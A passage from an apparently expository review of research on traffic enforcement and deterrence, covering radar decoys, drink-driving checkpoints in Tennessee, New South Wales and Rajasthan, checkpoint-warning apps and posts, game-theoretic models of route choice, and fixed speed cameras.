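If detectors make fast drivers slow down, highway agencies can slow those drivers by transmitting a radar signal with no officer present. In Texas, Pezoldt and Brackett placed 18 small battery-powered transmitters along ten miles of a two-lane road popular with truckers. The next day, trucks averaged 58.2 mph within range of the signals and 61.1 mph outside it. The average speed of cars did not differ significantly. The researchers had planned a four-day test, but when they returned for a second survey, all 18 transmitters were gone, including some that were hard to see and hard to reach. They presumed that one or more detector users had taken them.

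A larger trial took place on Interstate 75 in northern Kentucky, where engineers first installed decoys in 1986. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that unattended radar broke its regulations, and Congress then exempted that stretch of road for a demonstration. Pigman, Agent and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations*, recorded individual speeds while a roadside observer noted which vehicles had visible detectors. With the decoys on, the share of detector-equipped vehicles above 65 mph fell from 36.4% to 19.8%. Among vehicles without detectors, the share was about 28% with the decoys off and 27% with them on. This is good evidence that the decoys worked through the detectors. The decoys could therefore directly affect only a minority of drivers, since about 42% of trucks and 11% of cars had detectors.

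At one monitoring station, about 900 fewer vehicles a day exceeded the limit by 15 mph, or roughly 3% of northbound traffic. Average speeds fell by less than 2 mph. The Kentucky Transportation Research Program's *Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations* (1988), the version sent to Congress, found that the effect on crashes could not be measured because the state had diverted through trucks to another road around the time the first decoys were installed. A new speed limit nearby and planned reconstruction ruled out a longer comparison. The Department of Transportation recommended ending the trial.

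Trials in road work zones gave mixed results. Ullman (1991), in *Effect of Radar Transmissions on Traffic Operations at Highway Work Zones*, found that decoys had only a small effect on average speeds, with a slightly larger one on trucks and vehicles approaching above 65 mph. Ullman also found signs that severe braking near other vehicles became more common. Freedman, Teed and Migletz, in *Effect of Radar Drone Operation on Speeds at High Crash Risk Locations*, found moderately lower average speeds and fewer drivers more than 10 mph over the limit. In Kansas, decoys were followed by lower speeds at some points and higher speeds at others. Meyer concluded in *Drone Radar* that they were not an effective way to control speed.

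This may be partly because drivers learn which signals to ignore. Illinois highway officials told the Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse that drivers soon realised no police were present. Benekohal, Resende and Zhao (1993) found in *Temporal Speed Reduction Effects of Drone Radar in Work Zones* that a single decoy at first cut speeds by 8 to 10 mph but had no useful effect once drivers knew what it was. With two decoys, drivers could not be sure whether a signal came from police. Trucks then slowed by 3 to 6 mph in most cases, and the effect lasted through three hours of observation. Cars slowed by 3 mph in only two of six cases.

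### Alarms, silence and deterrence

Enforcement that reveals itself before it acts can control behaviour where people notice it, but it also lets them infer where they are safe. Suppose that police watch one stretch of road in ten, and that a detector gives timely warning of 90% of those patrols. For a driver who hears no alarm, the chance that police are present is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

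If speeding on that stretch is worth 50 to the driver and the penalty is 1,000, as in the earlier example, a silent detector lowers the expected penalty from 100 to 11, so the driver speeds. If instant-on radar or lasers mean the detector gives timely warning of only 20% of patrols, the chance of meeting police when it is silent rises to about 8%. The expected penalty is then 82, which is more than speeding is worth, so the driver has a reason to stay slow everywhere.

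Decoys instead make an alarm a less reliable sign of a patrol. With one decoy for every real patrol, half of all alarms would be false, but the driver would still slow down for every one, because a 50% chance of a 1,000 penalty is much worse than losing 50 by slowing down. Ignoring alarms would make sense only if decoys outnumbered patrols by more than 19 to one. But a silent detector between decoys would reassure drivers almost as much as before, so decoys suit a dangerous bend or a work zone better than a whole road network.

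Drivers who never notice hidden enforcement may not be deterred by it. Jones and Lacey compared two Iowa cities that stepped up speed enforcement in late 1994 and later added publicity. Dubuque used only radar and Council Bluffs only lasers. In Dubuque, the shares of vehicles at least 5 and at least 10 mph over the limit each fell by about 20%, while there was no reduction in Council Bluffs. Observers measured speeds when police were not enforcing the limit at that spot, so the drop in Dubuque was more than a brief reaction to detector alarms. Jones and Lacey suggest that radar signals may have made drivers with detectors more aware of the campaign as a whole.

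Two cities are too few to establish this, and they differed in other ways. Speeding tickets rose by 98% in Dubuque but by only 44% in Council Bluffs, which already had better compliance and had to give up speed checks from moving police cars for the study. Council Bluffs residents noticed the extra enforcement, but many drivers there came from Omaha, across the river. Jones and Lacey recommended using lasers alongside radar. This would let police advertise enforcement in general without giving drivers a reliable way to tell when a particular road was free of it.

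## Drink-driving checkpoints and location warnings

Police publicise drink-driving checkpoint programmes but try to keep the locations hard to predict, much as Jones and Lacey recommended for speed enforcement. Ordinary patrols look for erratic driving, so a drunk driver may hope to escape notice by driving carefully. AAAM's *Sobriety Checkpoints and Random Breath Testing for Alcohol* (2024), a position statement from an association of crash-injury specialists, gives this as a reason for checkpoints, where police stop people no matter how well they are driving.

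Police still catch very few offenders. In *Publicized Sobriety Checkpoint Programs*, Bergen, Pitan and colleagues (2014) put the American average at about 80 impaired journeys for every arrest, a detection rate of just over 1%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from people who decide not to drive because they overestimate the risk of being caught.

### Testing suspects or testing everyone

American police use selective breath testing. They may stop every vehicle, or every fifth or tenth, but they need a reason to suspect a driver before they can ask for a breath test. *Evaluation of Checkpoint Tennessee* (Lacey, Jones and Smith, 1999) reproduces a 1994 standing order of the Tennessee Highway Patrol that sets out the procedure. Troopers stop each vehicle for no more than a minute and look for signs of drinking. They ask for a licence, move the car aside and begin sobriety tests only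 if they notice something. Their torches contained a sensor that picks up alcohol on the breath, but the state's attorney general ruled that troopers had to hold the torch outside the window, where the sensor works less well.

The US Supreme Court allowed drink-driving checkpoints in 1990, judging them a minor intrusion. Twelve states still did not allow them in 2014, according to The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a summary of evidence for public health officials.

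In random breath testing, which Australia and several European countries use, police test every driver they stop. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Effective drink driving prevention and enforcement strategies*, they can stop any driver at any time, either at a conspicuous checkpoint or from a vehicle on normal patrol. A driver who has been drinking may get through an American checkpoint by acting sober for a minute, but this won't work where police test everyone they stop.

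### A public programme in an uncertain place

Denning, in *Public Service or Obstruction of Justice?*, writes that checkpoints work by deterring people from drink-driving rather than by catching them. A checkpoint that nobody hears about can deter only the drivers who pass through it, so police publicize their checkpoints. Tennessee's campaign included billboards, 720 minutes of television announcements in a year and regular news reports of arrests.

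Under the same standing order, district captains were to give the news media the date and county of each checkpoint three days to two weeks ahead, but they did not have to name the road. In the Australian state of Victoria, TAC's *Police can be anywhere, anytime* tells drivers to expect speed enforcement on back roads as well as highways, and drug tests from unmarked cars as well as at large testing stations. Such publicity makes drivers see a higher risk of being caught everywhere, without helping them choose a route that avoids police.

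Tennessee did not keep its checkpoint locations entirely secret. One driver wrote on a comment card that police would catch more drunks if they stopped advertising the exact location. Part of the Knoxville district's schedule also shows a pattern that regular drivers could have learned. Teams spent 90 minutes on each of three roads in Anderson County on 1 April 1994 and were due back on the same roads at the same hours two weeks later.

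### What American checkpoints did to crashes

Before the campaign, Tennessee's highway patrol ran 10 to 15 checkpoints a year. Between April 1994 and March 1995 it ran 882, including 238 with fewer officers and less equipment. About 144,000 vehicles passed through, and police arrested 773 drivers for drink or drug driving, roughly one for every 190 vehicles.

Lacey and colleagues found 20.4% fewer fatal crashes involving a drunk driver than they would have expected from the trend since 1988, or about nine fewer a month. Five surrounding states had a very small, statistically insignificant rise in such crashes, which makes a regional cause unlikely. Single-vehicle injury crashes at night, a common stand-in for drink-driving crashes, fell by only 5.5%. The reduction in fatal crashes lasted for at least 21 months after the formal programme ended, but the patrol still ran another 245 sobriety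 checkpoints and 1,327 general traffic roadblocks in the following year.

The evidence on why crashes fell is weaker. The researchers asked drivers at licence offices about the chance of arrest for drink-driving. The share who put it at 60% or more was 47% before the campaign, 43.5% during it and 47% at the end. Lacey and colleagues describe perceived risk as having improved, but these figures show no improvement. The share who admitted driving after drinking too much did fall, from 8.6% to 6.0%, and police noticed more women driving home men who had been drinking.

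If the national arrest figures roughly hold in Tennessee, many of those drivers greatly overestimated their risk. Their overestimate helps the police, but it also means accurate information could weaken deterrence even if it never helped anyone avoid a checkpoint.

Tennessee's result is better than most. Bergen and colleagues found ten American evaluations of publicised checkpoints, published between 2000 and 2012, that counted deaths or fatal crashes involving alcohol. The median result was a fall of 8.9%, and the middle half of the results were falls of between 3.5% and 16.5%. Six of the ten came from one campaign in the Mid-Atlantic region, where the figures fell in four states but rose by 1.8% in the District of Columbia and 10.7% in Maryland. Only West Virginia's change, a fall of 16.7%, was statistically significant.

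An earlier review of the same subject found a median fall of about 20% in crashes likely to involve alcohol. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Reducing Alcohol-impaired Driving* attributes the smaller recent figure mainly to progress on drink-driving, which left less room for improvement. Publicity probably matters too. Of the five evaluations that measured public awareness, the three with the largest increases in awareness also had the largest falls in deaths, though five evaluations are very few. The Community Guide warns that the results may not apply to a few checkpoints run over a short period.

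### Random breath testing in New South Wales

New South Wales began random breath testing on 17 December 1982, with heavy advertising. Homel, McKay and Henstridge report about a million tests in the first year, in a state with three million licensed drivers (*The Impact on Accidents of Random Breath Testing in New South Wales*).

The effects of earlier crackdowns elsewhere had faded. Britain introduced breath tests in 1967 with great publicity, but the benefit disappeared in about four years as drivers realised they were less likely to be caught than they had thought. Homel and others argued that random testing would stay effective for longer, because drinkers could not escape a random test by avoiding suspicion. This argument is good for drivers who trust their ability to look sober, but weaker for those who know where the police are.

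The raw figures were encouraging. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, gives an average of 22.12 fatal crashes a week in New South Wales in the five years before testing began and 17.23 in the five years after, a fall of 22%. But the weather, the economy and the number of drivers also changed over those ten years. Henstridge, Homel and Mackay, in a report for the Australian Department of Infrastructure (1997), allowed for such factors by analysing every day from 1976 to 1992. In simplified form, their model is

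log(expected crashes on day t) = other factors − a·e^(−t/τ) − b − c·E

where t is the time since testing began. The first new term is a launch effect of size a, which fades at a rate set by τ. The second, b, is a lasting effect of having the programme at all, and the third depends on E, the recent level of testing.

| Type of crash | Initial fall | Time for the launch effect to fade | Reduction in individual years |
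|---|---|---|---|
| All serious crashes | 19% | 15 months | 3 to 18% |
| Fatal crashes | 48% | 4.5 months | 17 to 42% |
| Single-vehicle crashes at night | 26% | 10 years | 3 to 26% |

"Fade" here means falling to a twentieth of the original size. The row for single-vehicle crashes at night is the most useful, because alcohol plays a part in more of them. An effect that shrinks to a twentieth over ten years is down to about an eighth after seven, so a 26% reduction would become about 3%, which is the model's figure for 1989.

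The reduction then recovered to 22% by 1992, which Henstridge and colleagues attribute to a large increase in police testing of drivers from late 1987. They estimated that an extra 1,000 tests a day was associated with 6% fewer serious crashes and 19% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night. (Homel and colleagues put the second figure at 12% in their shorter paper.) Each further increase in testing brought a smaller benefit. A single testing operation seemed to affect night-time crashes for about 18 months, evidently because drivers remembered it.

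Collisions between vehicles during school hours, when few drivers have been drinking, hardly changed. This strongly supports the view that testing caused the fall in the other crashes.

Span and Stanislaw found no such fading in *Evaluation of the Long Term Impact of a Deterrence-Based Random Breath Testing*. They compared the number of drivers who crashed during typical drinking hours with the number who crashed at other times. After testing began, the ratio fell by 26% for men and 21% for women, and it stayed down for ten years. They found no sign that the extra testing of the late 1980s reduced crashes further, but they could not tell whether it was needed to maintain the reduction. Their measure is also less precise, because only a little over 20% of drivers who crashed in drinking hours had been drinking. In both analyses, the programme was still preventing crashes a decade after it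 began, which few crackdowns achieve. According to Span and Stanislaw, it did so with moderate penalties, which fits Nagin's conclusion that certainty deters more than severity.

Neither team could separate the effect of the tests from that of the advertising. Tasmania is a rough comparison, because it began intensive random testing three weeks after New South Wales but spent almost nothing on publicity. Serious crashes there fell by 24% at first, but Henstridge and colleagues found no effect after about three months. They could easily have missed a modest effect, because the two Tasmanian regions they studied had fewer than two serious crashes a day. In Western Australia, serious crashes fell by 9% under an earlier programme that stopped short of full random testing, and by 13% under the full programme.

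The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) concludes that random testing permanently reduces alcohol-related crashes only if police test at least one driver in three each year, keep the programme going and sustain the media coverage. New South Wales later tested at well above that rate. *Boost the Bus*, a report by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, gives 4.9 million tests there in 2017, or 0.80 per licence, with one in 269 positive. In a year disrupted by Covid, the number of tests fell to 2.8 million and the share of positive results rose. NRMA called for more testing, but the pandemic also changed who was on the road and possibly whom police chose to stop, so these figures are poor evidence about deterrence.

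### Warnings on Twitter and Facebook

The New South Wales data end in 1992 and the Tennessee data in 1996, long before drivers could report a checkpoint from a phone. Some drivers could warn each other by CB radio, but they couldn't reach thousands of strangers at once.

In *Twitter as a Tool to Warn Others about Sobriety Checkpoints*, Seitz, Orsini and colleagues (2012) looked for checkpoint warnings during a national drink-driving crackdown. They chose one checkpoint in each of ten American cities over the weekend of 26 August 2011 and searched for posts from within 25 miles. They found 94 posts, of which 81 warned of the checkpoint's exact location and 13 only described going through one. Cleveland's checkpoint drew 26 warnings, and only the one in State College, Pennsylvania, drew none. Some of the people posting were defending a shared interest, and a few were businesses, including lawyers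 who represent drunk drivers. One warning in Denver also told people not to drive drunk.

The accounts that posted warnings had 64,270 followers in total. This is an upper limit on the audience, which was probably much smaller. The total double-counts anyone who followed two of the accounts, and many followers lived elsewhere or did not look at Twitter that night.

The share of checkpoints that attract a warning may matter more than the number of people who see the warnings. If nine in ten checkpoints attract one, finding no warning would reassure a driver as much as a silent radar detector does. In practice it would be less reassuring, since Seitz and colleagues found their checkpoints through news reports and so probably missed obscure ones, and a warning may be posted after the driver has set off.

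Apps and dedicated pages make checkpoints easier to find. Denning reports that about 10,000 people downloaded an app called Mr. Checkpoint before one New Year's Eve. Its developer said it discouraged drink-driving. A police sergeant in Wilmington, North Carolina, saw a local Facebook page similarly and hoped its readers would let someone sober drive.

That hope has some basis. A programme that relies on publicity gains some from every post about a checkpoint, and Seitz and colleagues suggest that the warnings could help police. Freeman, Parkes and Truelove, in *Does seeing it make a difference?*, asked Australian drivers about random breath testing and found that they saw it often enough for it to deter them, although the rate of actual tests would need to double. Drivers with more exposure were also more likely to say that they would not drink and drive again. If seeing a checkpoint deters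 drivers, reading about one might deter them a little. But Watson and Freeman, in *Perceptions and experiences of random breath testing in Queensland*, found that recent exposure mattered less than how much people drank and what they thought of drink-driving. Both studies rely on drivers' self-reports.

The most direct evidence on how people use warnings comes from drug users in Queensland, where police also carry out roadside drug tests. For *Police location pages and groups on Facebook*, Mills, Truelove and Freeman surveyed 890 motorists who had taken cannabis, methamphetamine or MDMA in the previous year. A quarter used the Facebook pages, and 94 people, about a tenth of the sample, used them to avoid drug tests. Those 94 rated the posts as more accurate than the other page users did.

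In *Is drug driving more common among those who know where the police are?*, Mills and Truelove (2024) also asked what people did after seeing a post. Their 640 respondents had all taken drugs in the previous 30 days, and 34% used the pages to find out about drug tests. They recalled 946 decisions to take a back road, twice the 473 decisions to delay driving, and some of those who delayed may only have been waiting for the police to leave. Users of the pages were more worried about being caught than non-users, and knew more about the penalties. Fear of punishment seems to have led these people to look for information more than it kept them off the road.

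This is the clearest sign that location warnings help offenders, but everyone in the group used drugs, and the evidence relies on their memories of their own decisions. It may not apply to a driver who has had three glasses of wine and has never heard of the pages. It also concerns drug tests, which are less common than breath tests. Victoria carries out at least 150,000 drug tests a year, and it carried out 4.1 million breath tests in 2017.

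None of the studies measured both warnings and crashes. The checkpoint studies measured crashes, and the studies of warnings measured posts, attitudes or choices people remembered making. In a 2012 review, the Community Preventive Services Task Force found no evidence on whether warning signs affect deterrence and asked for research on phone apps. *Road rule enforcement and where to find it* (2023) described the effect of such apps on offending as still unknown. Nobody has shown that shared warnings cancelled the benefit of a checkpoint programme, or that a programme kept its full benefit despite them.

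### A game of routes

US senators asked app stores to remove checkpoint apps. In *Police vs. smartphone DUI apps* (2011), a column published by the professional society INFORMS, the operations researcher Harrison Schramm then argued that the apps were useless to drunk drivers.

If every route home passes through the same place and police are there, an app cannot help the driver avoid them. The driver either gets caught or doesn't drive home, and Schramm counts both as a success for the police. Suppose instead that there are two routes, police can cover only one, and the app reports police on one of them. The driver can believe the report and take the other route, or disbelieve it and take the reported one. Police also see the report and can stay on that route or move to the other. The driver's payoff is −1 if caught and 0 otherwise.

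| | Police on the other route | Police where the app says |
|---|---|---|
| Driver believes the app | −1 | 0 |
| Driver does not believe the app | 0 | −1 |

If drivers always believed the app, police would always be on the other route, and drivers would then do better to disbelieve it. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, and the driver gets caught half the time, the same as without the app. With n routes, police cover each with probability 1/n, so the driver's chance of being caught is 1/n on any route, or 20% with five routes. (The column at one point gives 1/n as the chance of escaping, but a footnote corrects this.)

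The result depends on an assumption that Schramm puts in a footnote and calls a good one, that police can redeploy after a warning appears. To test it, let s be the chance that the checkpoint is still at the posted place when the driver sets out. If it has moved, suppose that it is equally likely to be on any of the other n − 1 routes. A driver who avoids the posted route then gets caught with probability

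(1 − s) / (n − 1)

This equals 1/n only when s is also 1/n. In that case, police choose afresh from all the routes, including their current one, so the warning gives no information about where they are now. The table uses five routes and the penalty of 1,000 from the earlier examples.

| Chance that the checkpoint is still there | Chance of being caught when avoiding it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
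| 20% | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 125 |
| 80% | 5% | 50 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

If police never move, the app protects its users completely, so Schramm's conclusion is wrong for an ordinary fixed checkpoint. But police can keep deterring people without making the app worthless, by moving some of the time. A driver who gains 50 from the trip will no longer find it worthwhile once more than one warning in five is out of date. Moving after every warning would be a mistake, because drivers would learn that the posted route was the safe one.

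These figures are based on assumptions that favour the police, namely that there is a checkpoint on one of the five roads every night and that it catches every drunk driver who reaches it. Two other assumptions, that every driver checks the app and that somebody has posted a warning in time, work in the drivers' favour. Schramm doubted that warnings would be posted in time, since the app depends on reports from people who have just driven past the police.

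Tennessee's teams could not easily have moved their checkpoints in response to warnings. A senior officer had to approve each site at least five working days ahead, and the supervisor could move to an alternative only if the first site proved unsafe. Each checkpoint also needed at least six officers and usually a specially equipped van. A warning posted soon after a checkpoint opened would therefore have been accurate for most of its 90 minutes, but not for the rest of the night. Police in New South Wales were more flexible because they relied increasingly on ordinary patrol vehicles.

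Police can also leave the checkpoint where it is and use the warning to catch drivers who read it. The Wilmington sergeant said that officers plan for drivers who try to go round. Suppose a second team waits, unannounced, on one of the other four roads, chosen at random. A driver who avoids the posted checkpoint then has a 25% chance of meeting the second team. Schramm also suggests posting false warnings until the app shows checkpoints everywhere. This would work like the decoy radar transmitters, and might fail in the same way once drivers learned to discount the warnings.

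A checkpoint with few officers costs $391 to $446, according to the Community Preventive Services Task Force, compared with $1,470 to $3,445 for one with regular staffing, so a police force could run at least three small checkpoints for the price of one large one. Small checkpoints seem to work, although the evidence is thin. In Jefferson County, Colorado, a programme of small, highly mobile checkpoints reduced deaths in alcohol-related crashes by 18%. In two West Virginia counties, teams of three to five officers ran weekly checkpoints, and the share of night-time drivers over the legal limit fell by 64%, though that change was not statistically significant. A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan compared moving checkpoints with fixed ones, but neither of these evaluations did.

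## Fixed and moving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Some police stations held every checkpoint in the same place, while others moved them among three roads. Night-time accidents clearly fell only where the checkpoints moved.

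### How the trial worked

The researchers ran a pilot with 40 police stations in autumn 2010 and a second round with 183 stations a year later, in an area with about 30 million people. Over the two rounds they assigned 75 stations to fixed checkpoints, 72 to rotating ones and 76 to a comparison group with no campaign. They drew lots within groups of stations that were in the same district, had similar accident records and were either all on a national highway or all off one.

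Before the draw, each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Fixed stations held checkpoints only at the first choice, on the same day each week where possible. Rotating stations moved their checkpoints among all three places on random days, following a schedule the researchers drew up. All checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm. Officers chose which vehicles to stop and tested only drivers who seemed drunk, as American police do.

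In the main round, the researchers also randomly assigned stations to hold one, two or three checkpoints a week for two to three months. The pilot stations all held two a week, for up to six weeks. A rotating station divided its weekly checkpoints among several roads, so each road got about a third as many as the single road at a fixed station with the same weekly number. With two a week, the fixed road was due a checkpoint on 29% of nights, and each rotating road on just under 10%.

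Police in Rajasthan had hardly ever used checkpoints to enforce the drink-driving law. Surveyors visited comparison stations on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven of them. The trial therefore measured the effect of starting enforcement almost from nothing, unlike most American and Australian studies.

The results come from police accident reports for the whole area that each station covered, so an accident that moved from one local road to another would still count. The reports did not record whether a driver had been drinking, so the researchers looked at accidents and deaths after dark. They compared changes at stations with checkpoints to those at the comparison stations over the same months.

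### Effects on accidents and deaths

An average station had about one night-time accident a month and one night-time death every two months. The table gives the estimated changes during the campaign and the 90 days after it, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −35% (−58% to −13%) |
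| Night deaths | −22% (−55% to +11%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

The difference between the two designs is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Rotating checkpoints may well save more lives, but there were too few deaths in the trial to tell.

These figures apply to checkpoints run by local officers. At a random subset of stations, teams from the police reserve ran the checkpoints instead, and the estimated effect on accidents was somewhat smaller. Averaged over both kinds of team, rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by about 30%. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019), in an earlier version with the same title, reported 29% for accidents and 30% for deaths. The abstracts of both versions give reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but in the results sections those figures are the average for all stations with checkpoints, fixed and rotating together.

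In the rotating areas, night accidents stayed about as low in the 90 days after the last checkpoint as they had been during the campaign. In the fixed areas, the estimates show no fall during the campaign and a fall of about a fifth afterwards, though the difference between the two periods could easily be chance. In these newer estimates, the gap between the designs narrows after the checkpoints stopped, whereas the 2019 version reported that it widened.

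Daytime accidents rose by about 6% in the areas with rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people travelled earlier. The rise was not statistically significant, but if it was real, it cancelled nearly half of the reduction at night.

Banerjee (2017) publicly registered the trial almost six years after the campaign ended, so the registration cannot show that the researchers chose these comparisons before they saw the results.

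### How drivers learned where police stood

The rotating checkpoints caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night than the fixed ones, although the fixed checkpoints stood in the best places for catching them. The difference was not significant. Fixed checkpoints caught an average of a little over one drunk driver a night, and that number fell by about one every ten weeks. It was also lower where police held checkpoints more often. At rotating checkpoints, neither time nor frequency made much difference.

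Accidents in the area around the fixed checkpoint barely changed, although arrests alone could have been taken as a sign that it was ending drink-driving. Banerjee and colleagues infer that drivers had switched to other roads, and the switch seems to have been quick. Duflo and colleagues found that in the first two weeks, fixed checkpoints caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones where police held one a week, but this advantage had already gone where they held two or more.

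The 2019 version also includes a check on this explanation. Stations with three rotating checkpoints a week and stations with one fixed checkpoint a week both police the first-choice road about once a week. But the catch fell significantly with each past checkpoint only at the fixed stations. This suggests that drivers left the road because they had an unpoliced alternative, not simply because they had often seen police there.

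After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint on the second-choice road in each area, including the comparison areas. They caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in the rotating areas than in the comparison areas. They caught 32% fewer in the fixed areas, where this road had never had a checkpoint, but that difference was not significant on its own and seemed to wear off within about 39 days. Still, the results gave no sign that fixed checkpoints had pushed drunk drivers onto the second road.

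To explain this pattern, Banerjee and colleagues built a model of a driver as a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, known as a multi-armed bandit. Each drunken trip brings some benefit and also gives the driver information about where the police are. In simplified notation, once a driver has first met a checkpoint, their estimate of the chance of meeting police on a road changes after each trip there to

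(a + x) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of nights of experience that the driver's existing belief is worth, a is the number of those nights with a checkpoint, and x is 1 if there was a checkpoint on this trip and 0 if not.

For the second road, the researchers estimated that n was about 8 and a was about 1, so drivers expected police there 12% of the time. Encountering one checkpoint would raise that to 21%, and one trip without police would lower it to 11%. For the first and third roads, n was close to zero, so a single encounter would convince a driver that police were there nearly every night of the campaign.

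In the model, a driver who meets police at a fixed checkpoint on the first road stops using it and is wary of the second. The driver expects few police on the third road, tries it and finds none. Where checkpoints rotate, the driver eventually meets police on the third road too and has no other road to try. A driver who then stays at home cannot see that the campaign has ended, which would help to explain why accidents stayed low afterwards.

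The model reproduces the direction of most of the results but underestimates the advantage of rotating checkpoints. In its simulated data, fixed checkpoints cut night accidents by 13% and rotating ones by 19%, a much smaller gap than in the trial. Some of its estimates are very imprecise, including the value of n for the second road. The evidence that drivers switched roads is stronger than the evidence for the model's account of how they thought.

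### Did police work harder at rotating checkpoints?

Police held only 980 (63%) of the 1,565 scheduled checkpoints that surveyors visited. The fixed and moving groups held almost exactly the same share, and their checkpoints lasted about as long and stopped about as many vehicles. The comparison would have been unfair if officers had skipped more of the fixed checkpoints, perhaps because they were bored with the same spot.

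Officers' effort did vary in other ways. Stations assigned three checkpoints a week were about 10 percentage points less likely to hold each one than stations assigned one, so they held fewer than three times as many. The reserve teams, who were monitored by GPS and hoped that good results would earn them a transfer, were 28 percentage points more likely than station officers to hold a checkpoint. They also caught about one more drunk driver each night, but accidents fell no further where they worked.

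The missed checkpoints weaken one piece of evidence for learning. When Banerjee and colleagues counted each missed checkpoint as a night with no arrests, arrests per checkpoint still fell as checkpoints became more frequent only at stations with fixed checkpoints. But the difference between fixed and moving checkpoints in how arrests changed from week to week was no longer significant.

The researchers also considered bribery, since officers could take money instead of issuing a ticket. Court records showed no significant difference in prosecutions between the two designs. The researchers also found no consistent effects on neighbouring police areas, so rotation is unlikely to have simply sent drunk drivers there.

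### When it pays to concentrate

The result seems to contradict *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010), which shows that police can sometimes prevent more crime by concentrating on one group than by spreading their checks evenly. In the paper's example, 50 of 100 citizens never offend, and the other 50 offend unless they are certain to be caught. Police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random from everyone, each person has a 50% chance of being checked, which deters nobody, and there are 50 crimes. Now suppose that half of each type of citizen has brown eyes and half has blue. If police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, there are only 25 crimes, all by people with blue eyes.

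Spreading enforcement thinly fails in this example because the risk of being caught is too low to deter anyone. Concentrating it raises the risk enough to deter at least some people. Concentration works best where the risk must reach a threshold before it deters people, but Eeckhout and colleagues also show that spreading enforcement evenly is better if each increase in risk deters fewer people than the last.

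They call a crackdown "random" if its target is arbitrary. People may be unable to predict the target long in advance, but they have to know it before they decide whether to offend. Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders similarly announced speed checks on a section of highway during a six-hour period, but they did not reveal the direction of travel and they hid the radar. On the two main highways, the estimated chance that a driver would pass a working radar rose from 1 or 2% to between 20 and 24%. Speeding fell by 2 to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model.

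The theory assumes that people cannot easily leave the group that police are watching, and in its example nobody can change eye colour. A Belgian driver could leave the highway, but only for slower country roads with traffic lights, whereas slowing down by 20 km/h on a 40 km section added about three minutes. Drivers in Rajasthan had much better alternatives. According to the fitted model, the first road attracted only slightly more drunk drivers than the second before the campaign, and the third attracted nearly as many. Drivers could therefore escape a crackdown at a fixed checkpoint by taking another road. Rotation meant fewer checkpoints on each road, but apparently still enough to deter drunk driving.

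Banerjee and colleagues used their model to work out how police should deploy 20 checkpoints in each area. Given drivers' beliefs in 2011, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 12 of them on the second and third roads. Announcing the campaign in advance raised the simulated reduction in drink-driving from 67% to 72%.

If drivers already knew the police's habits from long experience, the best plan would instead last 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the first road. The other 10% would still be essential, because without them drivers would know which roads were safe. In the 2019 version, the two campaigns lasted 82 and 21 days, and the shorter one had 75% of its checkpoints on the first road, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

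### Word of mouth and warnings

Most of the learning in the model comes from a driver's own encounters with police. Banerjee and colleagues tested indirectly for shared warnings. If people drive drunk one night in ten, few of them will see a given checkpoint, and few of those would have driven drunk again the next night. Without shared warnings, the immediate effect should therefore be small. If witnesses told everyone they knew, accidents should drop at once. The researchers found no such drop in the next three nights. But they could have missed an effect of word of mouth, because accidents were so rare that their estimate for the night after a rotating checkpoint is compatible with anything from an extra fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter.

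The trial did not measure warnings by phone, and it took place in mostly rural areas with few good alternative roads. A city driver with a warning app might find an open route even if police moved the checkpoint every night. Moving a checkpoint makes the previous night's warning out of date, but Rajasthan's teams followed a schedule fixed in advance, so a warning posted early in the evening could stay accurate until the checkpoint closed, as in Tennessee.

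*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes roadside police operations in Fortaleza, Brazil, that last from 30 minutes to eight hours. Drivers may hear of an operation within a couple of hours and avoid certain streets, so about 59% of the operations include officers on motorcycles who catch drivers turning away. Operations with motorcycles stop fewer vehicles than fixed ones because some officers are riding instead of checking cars.

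## Fixed, hidden and average-speed cameras

A speed camera checks every vehicle that passes without anyone having to stop the driver. In the year to June 2000, New Zealand's few dozen cameras made nearly 30 million such checks. Drivers have responded by sharing camera locations through maps and warning apps. How much this helps them depends on whether the camera stays in one place and whether it measures speed at a single point or over several kilometres.

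### Slowing down at a fixed camera

At a fixed camera site, sensors in the road time each vehicle over a very short distance, and a camera on a pole photographs those going too fast (New Zealand Controller and Auditor-General, *Bringing Down the Road Toll*, 2002). Because the pole doesn't move, one entry on a map can stay accurate for years and help every driver who passes, while a warning about a police checkpoint stays accurate for a few hours at most.

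Drivers need very little notice. If a car slows by 3 metres per second every second, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop, the distance it needs is

(v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × 3)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after, in metres per second. Slowing from 120 to 100 km/h takes about 57 metres, and slowing from 130 to 100 km/h takes about 89. New Zealand's rules at the time required camera vehicles to be visible from at least 50 metres. An app can warn drivers much earlier, so they need only ease off the accelerator.

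Drivers can speed up again as soon as they pass a camera. New Zealand police saw them do so, and the Controller and Auditor-General thought that always putting cameras in the same spot made the problem worse. Police policy also allowed only one camera at a time in each signposted area, so drivers had good reason to feel safe after passing one.

A speeding driver loses little time by slowing down for a known camera. On a 10 km road with a limit of 100 km/h, a driver who does 130 km/h throughout takes 4 minutes 37 seconds. Slowing to 100 km/h for the 500 metres around the camera adds about four seconds.

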